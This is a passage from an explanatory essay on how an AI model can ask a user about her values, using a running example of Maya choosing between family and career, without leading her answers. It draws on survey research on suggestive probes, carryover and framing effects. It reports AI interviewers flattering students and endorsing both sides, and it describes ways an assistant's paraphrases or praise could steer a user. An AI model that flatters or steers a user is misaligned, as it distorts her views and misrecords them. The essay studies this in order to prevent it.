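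This version gives Maya no statement to agree with and no argument for either side. The assistant should toss a coin to decide whether family or career comes first, and use the same order in the question and the list. "Both matter about equally" and "I have not settled this" need to be separate answers so that people who have weighed the two and found them equal are not grouped with people who have no view because they have never compared them. The last answer lets her reject the comparison.

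With these options, the assistant will probably hear "family" less often than with the original yes-or-no question, and it will get more answers that don't tell it how to write the letter. That is a reasonable tradeoff, because it will also record fewer rankings that users never made. If Maya says she hasn't settled the matter, the assistant can draft the acceptance she asked for and leave "family over career" out of its memory.

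## Follow-up questions that do not suggest an answer

Maya may ignore the list and type "Probably family, but it depends." The assistant then has to write a follow-up question on the spot. A careless follow-up can suggest an answer even if the original question was carefully balanced.

Survey researchers call a follow-up question a probe. A neutral probe asks for more without suggesting an answer, while a directive probe contains a possible answer or a reason for one.

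| Maya's answer | Neutral probe | Directive probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably family, but it depends." | "What does it depend on?" | "Does it depend on whether you'd miss bedtime?" |
| "Family." | "Can you tell me more about that?" | "Is that because of your daughter?" |
| "It's complicated." | "What do you mean by 'complicated'?" | "So you feel torn?" |
| "Work, I guess." | "Which of the five answers comes closest?" | "Would you say career, or both about equally?" |

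Neutral probes are part of standardized interviewing, in which every interviewer reads the same questions in the same words. Fowler and Mangione's 1990 book is a standard reference for the method. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) summarises the reasoning: if all interviewers give the same information and behave in much the same way, they have little opportunity to influence answers, or at least to influence them differently from one another. A survey can still compare groups if every interviewer pushes people slightly towards family, but if the assistant pushed Maya that way, it would get her answer wrong.

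### What suggestive probes do to answers

Trained interviewers often ask questions that suggest an answer without meaning to. In *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys*, Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen (1997) examined transcripts of 317 exchanges in which an interviewer probed, and found that nearly a quarter of the probes were suggestive. In these probes, the interviewer typically offered a possible answer and asked for a yes or no.

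In one example, an interviewer asks a pensioner how satisfied he is with his income, and he replies that it isn't easy but he isn't complaining. The interviewer should then read out all five answers, from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", but she asks him to choose between only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". He picks "dissatisfied", and she asks whether that is because he has a hard time making ends meet. He agrees, more or less. The survey now records that he is dissatisfied because he struggles to make ends meet, although he first said he wasn't complaining.

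His first reply, "Probably family, but it depends," could lead the assistant to ask a suggestive question in two ways. It didn't fit the answers on offer, and it could prompt the assistant to ask for his reasons. *Preventing mismatch answers in standardized survey interviews* (Ongena and Dijkstra, 2010) found that replies that didn't fit the answers on offer were the most frequent problem in a telephone survey and tended to trigger suggestive probing. *Inadequate interacties en informatievertekening in interviews* (van der Zouwen, Dijkstra and van de Bovenkamp, 1984) found that interviewers in a survey about housing and neighbours were especially likely to ask suggestive questions when they probed for the reasons behind an answer.

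To measure how much suggestive follow-up questions distort answers, Smit and colleagues ran an experiment with 235 people aged 55 to 89 in a small Dutch town. Interviewers asked whether they had had to adapt to getting older, waited for a first reaction, and then offered answers in one of three ways. One group heard three of the five possible answers, always including "now and then". A second group heard only "often" or only "not often", whichever they seemed to lean towards. A third group heard only the answer the interviewer thought fitted best.

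In the first group, 46% chose "now and then" and 25% chose "often" or "not often", compared with 19% and 58% in the second group. The suggestions also changed the correlation between people's answers and their age, which was 0.03 in the first group and 0.35 in the second. Two researchers could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether age mattered.

Some interviewers then used only neutral probes, such as "Can you tell me something more about this?" Others asked about adaptations to do with money, or with family and friends. Afterwards, all respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much growing older had influenced five parts of their lives. The median rating for contacts with family and friends was 15 among people who had heard only neutral probes and 50 among those who had been asked about family and friends. The median rating for finances was 10 with or without the probe about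 money.

The jump from 15 to 50 is large, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.035, and only three interviewers asked about family and friends, so their personal styles may have contributed. The same three had also offered a single answer to the previous question, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the probe. It is also unclear why money was different. Perhaps people have a firmer idea of how ageing has affected their finances than of how it has affected their friendships. If so, Maya's question is more like the one about friendships.

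Earlier experiments on leading questions had conflicting results. Smit and colleagues cite one from 1965 that found no more distortion in answers to leading questions than in answers to others, and one from 1970 in which directive questions could get people to report more controversial behaviour. A leading question can help someone admit something she has done and would rather hide. It might also help Maya if she puts her career first and is embarrassed to say so. But if she says yes to a question that makes ambition easy to admit, the assistant can't tell whether she already held that view or took it from the question.

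### When someone needs the question explained

Strict neutrality is a problem when people misunderstand the question. If Maya asks what "advancing" means, a strictly standardized interviewer can't tell her, because other people wouldn't get the same explanation. Critics of the method, notably Suchman and Jordan, argued that it could produce consistent answers to a question that people had understood differently.

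Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, tested an alternative called conversational interviewing. The interviewer reads the question as written, then explains what it means in whatever words seem useful. Participants answered on behalf of fictional people, so every answer was either right or wrong. In one case, they had a receipt for a floor lamp and had to say whether Dana had bought household furniture. The right answer was no, because the official definition counts a floor lamp as a lighting fixture. In easy cases, such as an end table, participants were almost always right whether or not the interviewer could explain the question. In cases like the lamp, they were far more accurate when the interviewer could explain it, though conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

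In *Clarifying Question Meaning* (2000), the same researchers, Conrad and Schober, tried the method on people's real purchases. Everyone had a standardized interview, followed by a second one that was either conversational or standardized. Hubbard and colleagues report that 22% of answers changed when the second interview was conversational, compared with 11% when it was standardized. More change does not necessarily mean better answers, but the interviewers also asked people who had said yes what they had bought. In the conversational interviews, 95% of the yes answers were for purchases that fitted the definition, compared with 57% in the standardized ones.

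*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found little sign, in a national face-to-face survey, that interviewers who speak freely each push answers in their own direction. The quality of the answers again improved.

It is less clear that these results apply to values. Hubbard and colleagues put five factual and five opinion questions to 490 Americans twice, and concluded that explanations helped with both kinds about equally. They judged quality by how many answers changed between the two interviews. That is reasonable for factual questions, like the one about the floor lamp, because earlier studies had shown that the changed answers were better. But there is no record to check an opinion against. An answer might change because the explanation cleared up a misunderstanding, or because it gave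 the person a view she didn't have before, and counting changes can't distinguish the two. Hubbard and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people knew what they were giving an opinion about, such as what "good times financially" meant. They deliberately set aside whether attitudes are stored or constructed, which is the main question for Maya.

Suppose she asks what the assistant means by its two options. It could say that "advancing" means taking jobs with more responsibility or pay, which tells her what the option refers to. It could also say that "time with your family" means being there while her daughter is growing up. This reminds her that childhood is short, even though it is phrased as a definition. By the test for reworded questions, the explanation adds a consideration, because it gives her a reason to choose family.

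The assistant can also ask Maya what would count as time with her family, and then keep to her definition in any later version of the question. A survey has to impose a definition because thousands of people must understand "family time" in the same way, but the assistant only needs Maya to mean the same thing each time she answers. Asking her to define it can still influence her answers. Zaller and Feldman's similar "stop-and-think" prompts brought out more mixed feelings.

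### What AI interviewers have done so far

Researchers have begun to use language models as interviewers, so there is now some evidence on whether a model can ask neutral follow-up questions. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2026) had OpenAI models interview people in Germany about migration, by text or voice, in the autumn of 2025. The final sample was 571 people.

All the interviewers had instructions to stay neutral. A longer version of the instructions spelled out what this meant:

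- Leave assumptions out of the question. The instructions give the example of asking what someone thinks of an immigration law without adding that it "is important for our economy".
- Don't evaluate answers. "That is an important thought" is out, and "Thank you" or "I have noted that" is acceptable.
- Before following up, consider whether the person has answered fully, whether a further question would be useful, and whether there have been too many already.
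- Prefer questions that begin with "what", "how" or "why", and ask people to explain their own words.

These are sensible rules, but Wuttke and colleagues do not report whether the longer instructions worked better than the shorter ones. Some of the suggested follow-ups also make certain considerations more prominent, even though they don't favour an answer. For example, asking what direct experience someone has had with people from a migration background draws more attention to personal encounters than to, say, housing or border control. Smit and colleagues' probe about family and friends was a question of this kind. There is also evidence that even a nondirective conversation with an AI can shift the values people report.

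Before the main study, research assistants pretended to be difficult respondents, for example by talking nonsense or trying to sabotage the interview, and checked the model's behaviour against a list of possible faults. The team also tried GPT-5, which had just come out, but it asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. They went back to GPT-4o, the older model they had written the instructions for. A newer model may not be a better interviewer, so a company that updates its assistant would need to test its follow-ups again.

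Participants rated the AI interviewer as impartial, and fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. These results are encouraging, but people may not notice when they have been gently steered. A stronger check would randomly assign people to neutral or directive probes and compare their later answers, as the Dutch experiment did.

For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a voice model only brief instructions, had it interview 15 university students about their use of AI, and classified all 428 of its turns. Only 21 turns asked for more detail about something the student had just said. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained more than one, although the instructions said to ask one at a time. Students often answered only the first. The model also interrupted students, left long silences, and in one case ended the interview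 while the student was still engaged.

The study was small, and the model dates from June 2025, so the exact percentages matter little now. The most relevant finding for Maya is about agreement. After one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, the model called these "great examples" and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about possible downsides. The student said there were many and described how jobs might change, and the model replied "you're right", endorsing both sides within a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between affirming a student's contribution and endorsing a position she hasn't settled on, and they found that the model did both without appearing to separate them.

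Compared with ordinary surveys, the interviews mostly added detail. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a standard web survey or to chatbots that probed their answers. The chatbots got more detailed and informative answers, but people's experience of the survey was slightly worse. Wuttke and colleagues found that people with similar positions could have quite different things in mind. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar scores on a scale about immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters.

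That study can't show whether the interview changed anyone's position, because everyone took the standard survey after the interview, which may have influenced their answers. A large majority said the interview captured their views much better than the survey did. They may well be right, but someone who worked out their view during the interview could feel the same way.

Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, judged that AI voice interviewers already do better than automated phone surveys that play recorded questions, but considered the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions inconclusive. They write approvingly that an AI interviewer can ask someone who says just "liberal" whether she means "somewhat liberal" or "very liberal". This question is harmless if those are the only liberal answers on the list and she is sure she is a liberal. If she was hesitating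 between "liberal" and "moderate", the model has repeated the mistake the interviewer made with the pensioner.

### How a follow-up can lean

The assistant's paraphrases deserve the most suspicion because they seem helpful. If Maya says "probably family" and the assistant replies "So family comes first for you", it has turned a hesitant answer into a firm one, and she would have to correct it to show that she was unsure. But paraphrasing also shows people that someone is listening. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study liked it when the model restated what they had said, but found its stock phrases hollow. The safest compromise is for the assistant to quote Maya's words, including "probably", and ask about them.

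Praise is harder to make neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest praising a person's effort without commenting on her position, which makes sense for an interview that depends on people talking at length. Praise is riskier when an assistant is checking Maya's values. If the assistant thanks her for being thoughtful when she chooses family and says only "noted" when she chooses career, she may reasonably conclude that it prefers the first answer. Saying "thanks" after every answer avoids this.

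An open, polite follow-up question can still be one-sided. "What do you miss most about your evenings?" contains no answer, but nothing Maya says in reply is likely to favour the promotion. If the assistant wants to ask about particular considerations, it should ask about both sides, though it then has to choose which comes first. Asking "What does it depend on?" lets her choose the considerations herself.

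Asking a user to confirm a summary encourages them to agree with it. Some of the chatbots in Barari and colleagues' experiment sorted people's answers into categories and then asked them to confirm the choice. People sometimes agreed with a wrong category, which slightly increased the number of false positives. Two of the four topics, occupation and preferred news source, were factual, so people presumably knew the right answer. The other two, the economy and the most important national issue, were matters of opinion and so closer to Maya's question. If she is unsure what she thinks about family and career, she has little to check a summary against. Asking "What would you change in this?" at least invites a correction, but it would be better to let her write the summary herself.

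Neutral follow-up questions can also suggest an answer if the assistant asks them only after certain answers. An assistant that accepts "family" at once but asks "Can you tell me more about that?" whenever someone says "career" is treating "career" as an answer that needs a defence. It should follow up in the same way whichever answer it gets.

### A follow-up with Maya, before and after

Suppose the assistant asks Maya its balanced question about family and career, and she replies, "Probably family, but it depends." It responds with praise, a paraphrase and a question about her daughter, and she says yes. It then offers a summary, she says "I guess so", and it stores "family over career" in its memory. Each of its follow-ups sounds friendly but steers her toward choosing family.

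| What the assistant writes | How it leans | A neutral alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a lovely way to see it." | Approves of her position, which makes it awkward to change | "Thanks." |
| "So your family comes first." | Drops "probably" and "it depends" | "You said 'it depends'." |
| "Is that because you miss evenings with your daughter?" | Offers a reason for one side and asks her to agree | "What does it depend on?" |
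| "So you'd rather protect your evenings than take on more at work, right?" | Replaces the question with a narrower one, uses a warm verb and asks for assent | "Which of the five answers comes closest?", with the full list again |

In the rewritten version, the assistant thanks her and asks only what it depends on. She might say the hours, and whether she could work from home some days. The assistant then shows her all five answers again, in the same order as before, and asks which comes closest. She might still choose her family, or now choose "I have not settled this".

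Either way, the assistant has learned something it can use in the letter. It can ask whether she knows what the hours would be, or offer to ask her employer before she accepts. If it stores anything, it should store what she said, including the "probably" and the conditions.

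## Asking one person several versions

A balanced question and neutral follow-ups reduce the assistant's influence on Maya's answer, but they can't show whether she would have answered another version differently. To find out, the assistant has to ask her that version too.

Asking each person both versions is a within-person design, unlike the split ballot, which is a between-person design that gives each person only one version. The within-person design lets the researcher see who changes their answer. Its drawback is carryover, meaning that giving the first answer can affect the second.

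Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, treat each answer as the sum of the person's baseline answer at that moment, the effect of the wording and, for the second question, the carryover from the first. Suppose Maya answers on a scale from 0 (career matters far more) to 10 (family matters far more). If she were asked only one version, she would say 7 to one that emphasises family and 5 to one that emphasises career. The assistant asks the family version first, and she says 7. When it then asks the career version, she sticks to her earlier answer and says 7 again. The wording lowered her second answer by two points and carryover raised it by two, so the assistant sees no difference. A user whose view is a steady 7, whatever the wording, would give the same two answers.

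A researcher with a large sample can avoid this problem by counterbalancing the two versions, so that half the people get each version first. The first answers are unaffected by the other version, so on their own they form an ordinary split-ballot experiment. Adding the second answers makes the estimate more precise, and it remains accurate if the average carryover is the same in both orders, even if it isn't zero.

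The usual test for unequal carryover is weak, however. Liu and Zhang took data from about 450 people who had answered questions about both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. They subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers, which would bias the combined estimate by 0.10 points, more than a third of the wording effect. The test still failed to detect a problem. An assistant that asks one user the questions in one order can't run this test at all.

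### How the first answer affects the second

The simplest source of carryover is memory. Maya may recall that she said "family" a minute ago and repeat it without considering the new wording. People in surveys seem to keep track of their answers less well than one might expect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments with 13,163 American adults. In three of them, people answered the same question twice, in many cases after reading something about the topic in between. About 30% gave a different answer the second time, and half of those people said their view had stayed about the same. But they were answering a string of questions about topics such as foreign aid and imported medicines. Maya may keep better track of her answers because she is talking about her own life and her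 first answer is probably still on the screen.

She may also remember her answer, feel drawn to a different one, and repeat the first because she doesn't want to look indecisive. Jordan and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among people who accurately reported whether their answers had changed, the new information had a 54% smaller effect than it had on people who answered only once. Among the rest, the effect was 2% smaller. People who remember their first answer may be trying to stick to it, but Jordan and colleagues urge caution about this interpretation. Someone whose answer never changed only has to say so to be accurate, so the accurate group may include more people whom the information didn't affect.

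A third possibility is that Maya treats her first answer as evidence about herself, even if she has no wish to look consistent. She said family, so she concludes that she must be someone who puts family first. This is most likely if she had no ranking before the assistant asked, because she then has little else to go on. A wording-robustness check may therefore work worst for the users it is supposed to identify, those who construct an answer when asked. They may base later answers on the first one because they have no prior endorsement to consult.

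Finally, Maya may wonder why the assistant is asking again. She may take the repeated question as a sign that her first answer was wrong and switch, or as a test of her resolve and answer more firmly. Both would be demand effects, which are changes caused by her guess at what the assistant wants. Memory, consistency and self-inference all tend to make her answers agree, but a demand effect could make them more or less alike.

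### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

A long series of sensible answers can depend on an arbitrary starting point. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people valued familiar products and simple experiences. The experimenters first introduced an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from the person's own social security number. This number strongly influenced the first valuation, but later valuations responded in an orderly way to obvious differences in quality or quantity.

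Suppose one person starts from a high arbitrary number and prices an ordinary bottle of wine at $30 and a better one at $40. Another starts from a low number and says $10 and $15. Both would pay more for the better wine, and both could price many more bottles without contradicting themselves. Someone who saw only one person's prices would probably conclude that the person knew what wine was worth to them. A researcher can see the effect of the arbitrary number only by comparing people who started from different ones.

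Ariely and colleagues found that the effect was not limited to cash prices and that experience with a product did not reduce it. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, a short project description, goes further, suggesting that preferences are malleable until a person makes a first decision, which then "imprints" them. If values worked like this, the assistant's first question would have an outsized influence, and every later version would mostly measure how well Maya kept to her first answer.

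It is uncertain how far this applies to Maya. People rarely have an exact price in mind, whereas she only has to say which of two things matters more. The danger is greater when the assistant asks her for an amount. If it begins with "Would you want to keep at least four evenings a week free?", she might say four, then three if the pay were much better, and five if her daughter were ill. If it had begun with one evening, she might have said two, then one for the better pay and three for the illness. Either way, her answers change with pay and her daughter's health as they should, so rewording the later questions wouldn't reveal that the starting point came from the assistant.

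### Defending an answer one never gave

A person's views can even shift towards an answer she never gave. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly alter some of a person's answers and present them as her own. In the first of two experiments, 140 people stated their opinions on prominent political issues. Those who were tricked into accepting and defending the altered answers moved towards those views afterwards.

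Strandberg and colleagues attribute the change to false beliefs and confabulation. People were wrong about what they had said before, and they sincerely gave reasons for a position they had not taken. Those reasons weren't necessarily bad. Someone who argues for the other side of an issue may find a consideration that convinces her, and it may go on convincing her after she has forgotten how she came to it. Strandberg and colleagues also note that political views can be stable in everyday life but flexible once people start to argue for them.

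An assistant could easily misstate Maya's answers by accident, even though it has no reason to falsify them on purpose. If she says "Probably family, but it depends" and the assistant later writes "Earlier you told me that family comes first. Why is that?", it has given her a firmer answer than her own and asked her to defend it. Her reply to the next version may then reflect the defence she gave. This is a milder change than reversing someone's position on a political issue, so the effect is probably smaller.

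Asking Maya for her reasons also carries a risk, even when the assistant has quoted her correctly. "Can you tell me more about that?" favours neither side, but if the assistant asks it between two versions, Maya may build a case for her first answer just before the assistant checks whether she will keep it. If the assistant plans to ask a second version, it should do so before asking for her reasons.

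### People who change their answers anyway

People often give inconsistent answers to two versions of a question, so carryover isn't overwhelming. Most of the Las Vegas gamblers who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the long shot. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared experiments that measured people's answers repeatedly with ones that measured them once. The two designs tended to give the same results across six studies.

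The data on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" that Liu and Zhang reanalysed came from one of those studies. In their first answers, people rated spending on "assistance to the poor" 0.289 points higher than spending on "welfare" on the three-point scale. In the second answers the gap was 0.268 points, so having just answered one version hardly changed it. Since no one's two answers could differ by more than two points, the combined gap of 0.278 means that at least 14% of people gave the two labels different answers within one survey.

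Jordan and colleagues repeated this test with far more people and found somewhat more carryover. Each person answered some questions in only one version and others twice, which allowed a direct comparison. Asking twice made the effects 20% smaller on average. In the three experiments where the same people saw both wordings, the reduction was 15% and could have been due to chance.

| What changed between the two versions | Difference when people saw one version | Difference when people saw both |
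|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | 0.202 | 0.159 |
| Affirmative action for racial minorities or for women | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| A methadone clinic a quarter of a mile or two miles away | 0.113 | 0.101 |

These figures come from Jordan and colleagues' sample from a randomly recruited national panel, with answers scored from 0 to 1. In another sample, the clinic's distance had a much larger effect when people saw both versions (0.126 instead of 0.071). Perhaps seeing two distances made people think about distance, and this carryover drove their answers further apart.

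For someone designing a survey, losing 15% or 20% of an effect is worth accepting for much greater precision, and Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement in most cases. The results are less reassuring for an assistant. A clinic two miles away is different from one around the corner, and a person can support affirmative action for women but not for racial minorities without contradicting herself. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are also separate questions for at least some people. These experiments therefore show that people who answer twice still report differences they could justify. They are weaker evidence of what people do when the second version differs only in emphasis, and they can't show how much carryover affected any one person's answers.

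Changed answers are also hard to interpret, because a person's measured attitude can vary with the test. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four standard tests of their willingness to take risks, in random order and with real money at stake. In one, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each from a set of 100, knowing that one box held a "bomb" that would wipe out their earnings. In another, they picked one of six options, from a certain €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing. Each choice is compatible with a range of attitudes to risk, and the researchers counted a pair of choices as stable if the two ranges overlapped. On average, students were stable in 2.8 of the six possible pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random.

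Holzmeister and Stefan argue that people knowingly took different risks in different tests, which is hard to describe as inconsistency. They therefore resist the conclusion that most of the students had no settled attitude to risk. After each choice, the students rated how risky it was, and on average they gave higher ratings in the tests where they had taken more risk. Students who were better with numbers were no more stable across tests than the others.

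This may be too generous. The students rated each choice just after making it, with the choice in front of them, and someone can recognise that a bet is risky without having had a reason to take more risk that time. But Holzmeister and Stefan are right that any test of whether a preference is stable assumes that the different methods measure the same preference, and any test of the methods assumes that the preference is stable. If Maya chooses family in one version and career in another, the assistant can't tell from her two answers alone whether her view is unsettled or the versions were really different questions.

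### Ways to reduce carryover

The assistant could try to make the second answer more independent of the first, or could avoid needing a second answer, but each approach involves a tradeoff.

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Wait days between versions | The decision may come first | Her life or mood may have changed in the meantime |
| Put the versions in different tasks | She doesn't know that she is being tested | Each task brings in considerations of its own |
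| Ask about concrete cases | It takes many questions to find a pattern | Details can justify different answers |
| Randomise the first version across users | It needs many users and careful records | It measures the effect of wording on users in general |

Spacing the questions a few minutes apart, the usual remedy, doesn't seem to be enough. Jordan and colleagues varied how much other material came between the two questions, from nothing to about 20 items. They expected more distance to bring the results closer to those of a one-question survey. Instead, each additional item made the effects smaller by a little over 1% of their average size. This is weak evidence that distance does harm, because people with longer gaps had usually also answered more of the other repeated questions in between, which may have affected them. Still, the result gives an assistant little reason to think that chatting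 about flights for five minutes will make Maya answer afresh.

Waiting days or weeks between versions is more promising, and it is easier for an assistant that Maya uses every day than for a survey researcher, who has to find people again. But people often change their answers over time even when the question stays the same. If Maya says "family" on Monday and "career" two weeks later, the new wording may have changed her answer, or she may have had a good two weeks at work. To tell which, the assistant would need to know how much her answers vary when the wording doesn't. It would have to repeat one version as well as try others, and each repetition brings back some of the carryover that the waiting was supposed to remove.

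The assistant could also disguise the repetition by asking the family version while drafting Maya's letter and the career version while helping her plan next year's training. She would be less likely to notice that the question was repeated, so she would have less reason to defend her first answer or guess at a purpose. But planning her training will bring her career to mind, just as a letter about a promotion may bring her lost evenings to mind, so the change of setting that hides the question also changes what she is thinking about when she answers. She might also object to the secrecy if she found out, which matters more for an assistant she relies on than for an anonymous survey.

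Asking about concrete cases avoids the awkwardness of repeatedly asking about the same value. When a client proposes a call at seven on Thursday evening, the assistant can ask Maya whether to accept, decline or suggest another time. She has to decide that anyway, so her answer is useful even if it reveals nothing about her values. But she can put her family first and still take the call because her daughter is at a friend's house that night. The assistant would need to see a pattern over many evenings before it could infer much about the value. Her early answers may also influence later ones. If she accepts the first call because she is in a hurry, she may start to treat evenings as available to clients, and her later decisions could be consistent with that hurried choice.

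The last remedy is to drop Maya's second answer and return to a split ballot across the company's users, comparing only their first answers. These can't contain carryover from the other version, though they may still reflect whatever the user was discussing beforehand. The comparison could also detect the effect of an arbitrary starting point, which no amount of questioning could reliably reveal in one person. If users who start with "at least four evenings" ask for far more free time than users who start with "at least one", the company knows that the opening number is affecting the answers and can remove it from the question.

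It still won't know whether the number influenced Maya, but it can have the assistant store the version she received along with her answer, so that a later question can use a different version. That may help with the next job offer. If she has to reply to this one by Friday, the assistant will have to write the letter using her first answer and at most one more, which the first may have influenced.

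## What agreement across versions implies

Suppose Maya says that family matters more to her than her career, and says so again when the assistant words the question in favour of her career. Economists have studied a similar problem: people's savings, purchases and privacy settings can change with the default or the order of the options, so anyone designing a policy for their benefit has to decide which of their choices to go by. Two of the economists' proposals rely on agreement across these different ways of presenting a choice, called frames.

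### Ranking options only where choices agree

Economists usually infer that option x is better for someone than option y if she picks x when both are available. This inference fails when she picks x under one frame and y under another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest ranking x above y (written x P* y) only if she never chooses y, under any frame, when x is available. If her choices conflict, they accept the ambiguity and leave x and y unranked.

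Under this rule, the assistant could rank family above career for Maya only if she never answered "career" to any version of the question. One such answer would remove that ranking, but it wouldn't put career first. Adding versions can therefore remove a ranking but can't restore one, and agreement across two mild rewordings is much easier to get than agreement across eight varied ones.

To separate the frame from the option itself, Bernheim and Rangel also ask whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. If so, the feature belongs to the option. A planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can go by the colour the recipient would choose, because the colour is the same whoever picks it. An arbitrary number the recipient saw just before choosing is part of the act of choosing, so it belongs to the frame. This test suits an assistant that acts on a user's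 behalf. Maya loses the same evenings whoever writes the letter, so those evenings are part of the option. The order in which the assistant listed her answers belongs to the frame.

If Maya's answers conflict, the assistant can ask which one she stands by, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, made under its own frame. In their example, someone prefers y when deciding a day ahead and x when the moment arrives. She would have to choose between those two choices in advance, so she would again be deciding ahead of time, as she was when she preferred y. Similarly, if Maya says "career" at work on Thursday and "family" at home on Sunday, asking her on Sunday evening which answer to trust mostly gets her Sunday view again.

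They do allow an observer to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The assistant could likewise discard Maya's answer to a reversed question if she says she misread it.

The rule can also allow a range of answers. If an arbitrary opening number could move Maya's request from three free evenings a week to five, every number from three to five would be defensible on Bernheim and Rangel's account. If the opening number hardly changed her request, the range would shrink almost to a single number.

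None of this requires Maya to have had a ranking before the assistant asked. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can guide a planner in their own right, without having to reveal an underlying preference. On their view, if Maya picked family in every version, the assistant could act on that even if she had made up her mind during the conversation. That may be enough for writing a letter, but the assistant still would not know whether she had endorsed putting family first before it asked.

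### What consistent people prefer

Goldin and Reck (2018) make a stronger claim in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. They assume that a person really does prefer one option, meaning that it better serves her own objectives, and use consistency across frames to find out which. Their method needs only one choice from each person, so carryover can't affect it.

In Goldin and Reck's main example, a company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Customers have to give permission under an opt-in policy, while under an opt-out policy the company has permission unless they object. Goldin and Reck suppose that 40% of customers consent under opt-in and 65% under opt-out.

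Write D = 0 for opt-in and D = 1 for opt-out. Each customer has a choice she would make under each policy, Y(0) and Y(1), where 1 means consenting and 0 means refusing. The company sees only one of these, Y, and never sees Y*, the option she prefers. A customer is consistent if Y(0) = Y(1). Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | Y* does not depend on D | The policy doesn't change which option she prefers |
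| Frame exogeneity | (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | Which policy she gets is unrelated to how she would choose under either |
| Consistency principle | If Y(0) = Y(1), then Y = Y* | If she would choose the same option under both policies, she prefers that option |
| Frame monotonicity | Y(1) ≥ Y(0) | Anyone whose choice depends on the policy consents under opt-out and refuses under opt-in |

Frame separability has the same requirement as the test for whether two wordings are versions of the same question. Someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what she wants. It can be hard to tell whether the assumption holds. In a later paper, *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020), Goldin and Reck consider a planner who does not know whether a default changed people's choices through a real preference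 or a mistake. In a broad class of models, the planner can't work out the best policy without resolving that uncertainty. Frame exogeneity is easier to secure because random assignment guarantees it.

Frame monotonicity implies that everyone who consents under opt-in would also consent under opt-out, so 40% of customers would consent either way. It also implies that everyone who refuses under opt-out would refuse under opt-in, so 35% would refuse either way. That makes 75% of customers consistent, and the other 25% go along with whichever policy they get. By the consistency principle, about 53% of the consistent customers (0.40/0.75) prefer to consent.

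The calculation doesn't show what the other 25% prefer. Between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to consent, depending on how many of that 25% do. Goldin and Reck's real data suggest that the 25% can't be assumed to resemble the consistent customers. At a large American company, 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9% did when the company enrolled them automatically. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. Among the employees who followed the default, the estimated share who preferred to join was about 71% by one method of extrapolation and 56% by another.

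Consistency was also much more common among the company's better-paid employees. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) varied the default and the price range when they asked people to value their Facebook data, and these changes affected some groups of consumers more than others. So if Maya's answer changes with the wording, the assistant shouldn't assume she would agree with what its more consistent users tend to say.

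### Why consistency might not reveal a preference

The consistency principle is an assumption that the data can't confirm, because nobody observes Y*. Goldin and Reck give an example in which it fails. People choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and a coin toss decides which is the default. Some people accept the default. Others choose actively but give too much weight to the present by their own long-run standards, so they take the smaller sum whichever option is the default. Anyone applying the method would conclude that they prefer the smaller sum, although some of them would be better off with the larger one by those same standards.

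Varying the default can expose only the mistakes that the default causes. If people make the same mistake whatever the default is, it looks just like a preference. Maya's answers could likewise agree because something in the conversation favoured "family" in every version.

Goldin (2017), in *Libertarian Quasi-Paternalism*, argues that assuming consistent people are mistaken is more paternalistic than assuming inconsistent people are. If a person's preference stays the same while her choice changes with the frame, she must have chosen wrongly at least once. A consistent person has given no such sign of error. This is a good reason for an assistant to defer to a user whose answers stay the same across versions, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right.

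The assistant also has a problem that Goldin and Reck avoid by using one choice per person. They count someone as consistent if she would give the same answer to each version when asked it on its own. When one person answers both versions, her first answer can influence her second and hide a difference. Two matching answers in one conversation therefore don't establish that Maya is consistent in their sense, let alone that the consistency principle is true of her.

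### Answering against the pull

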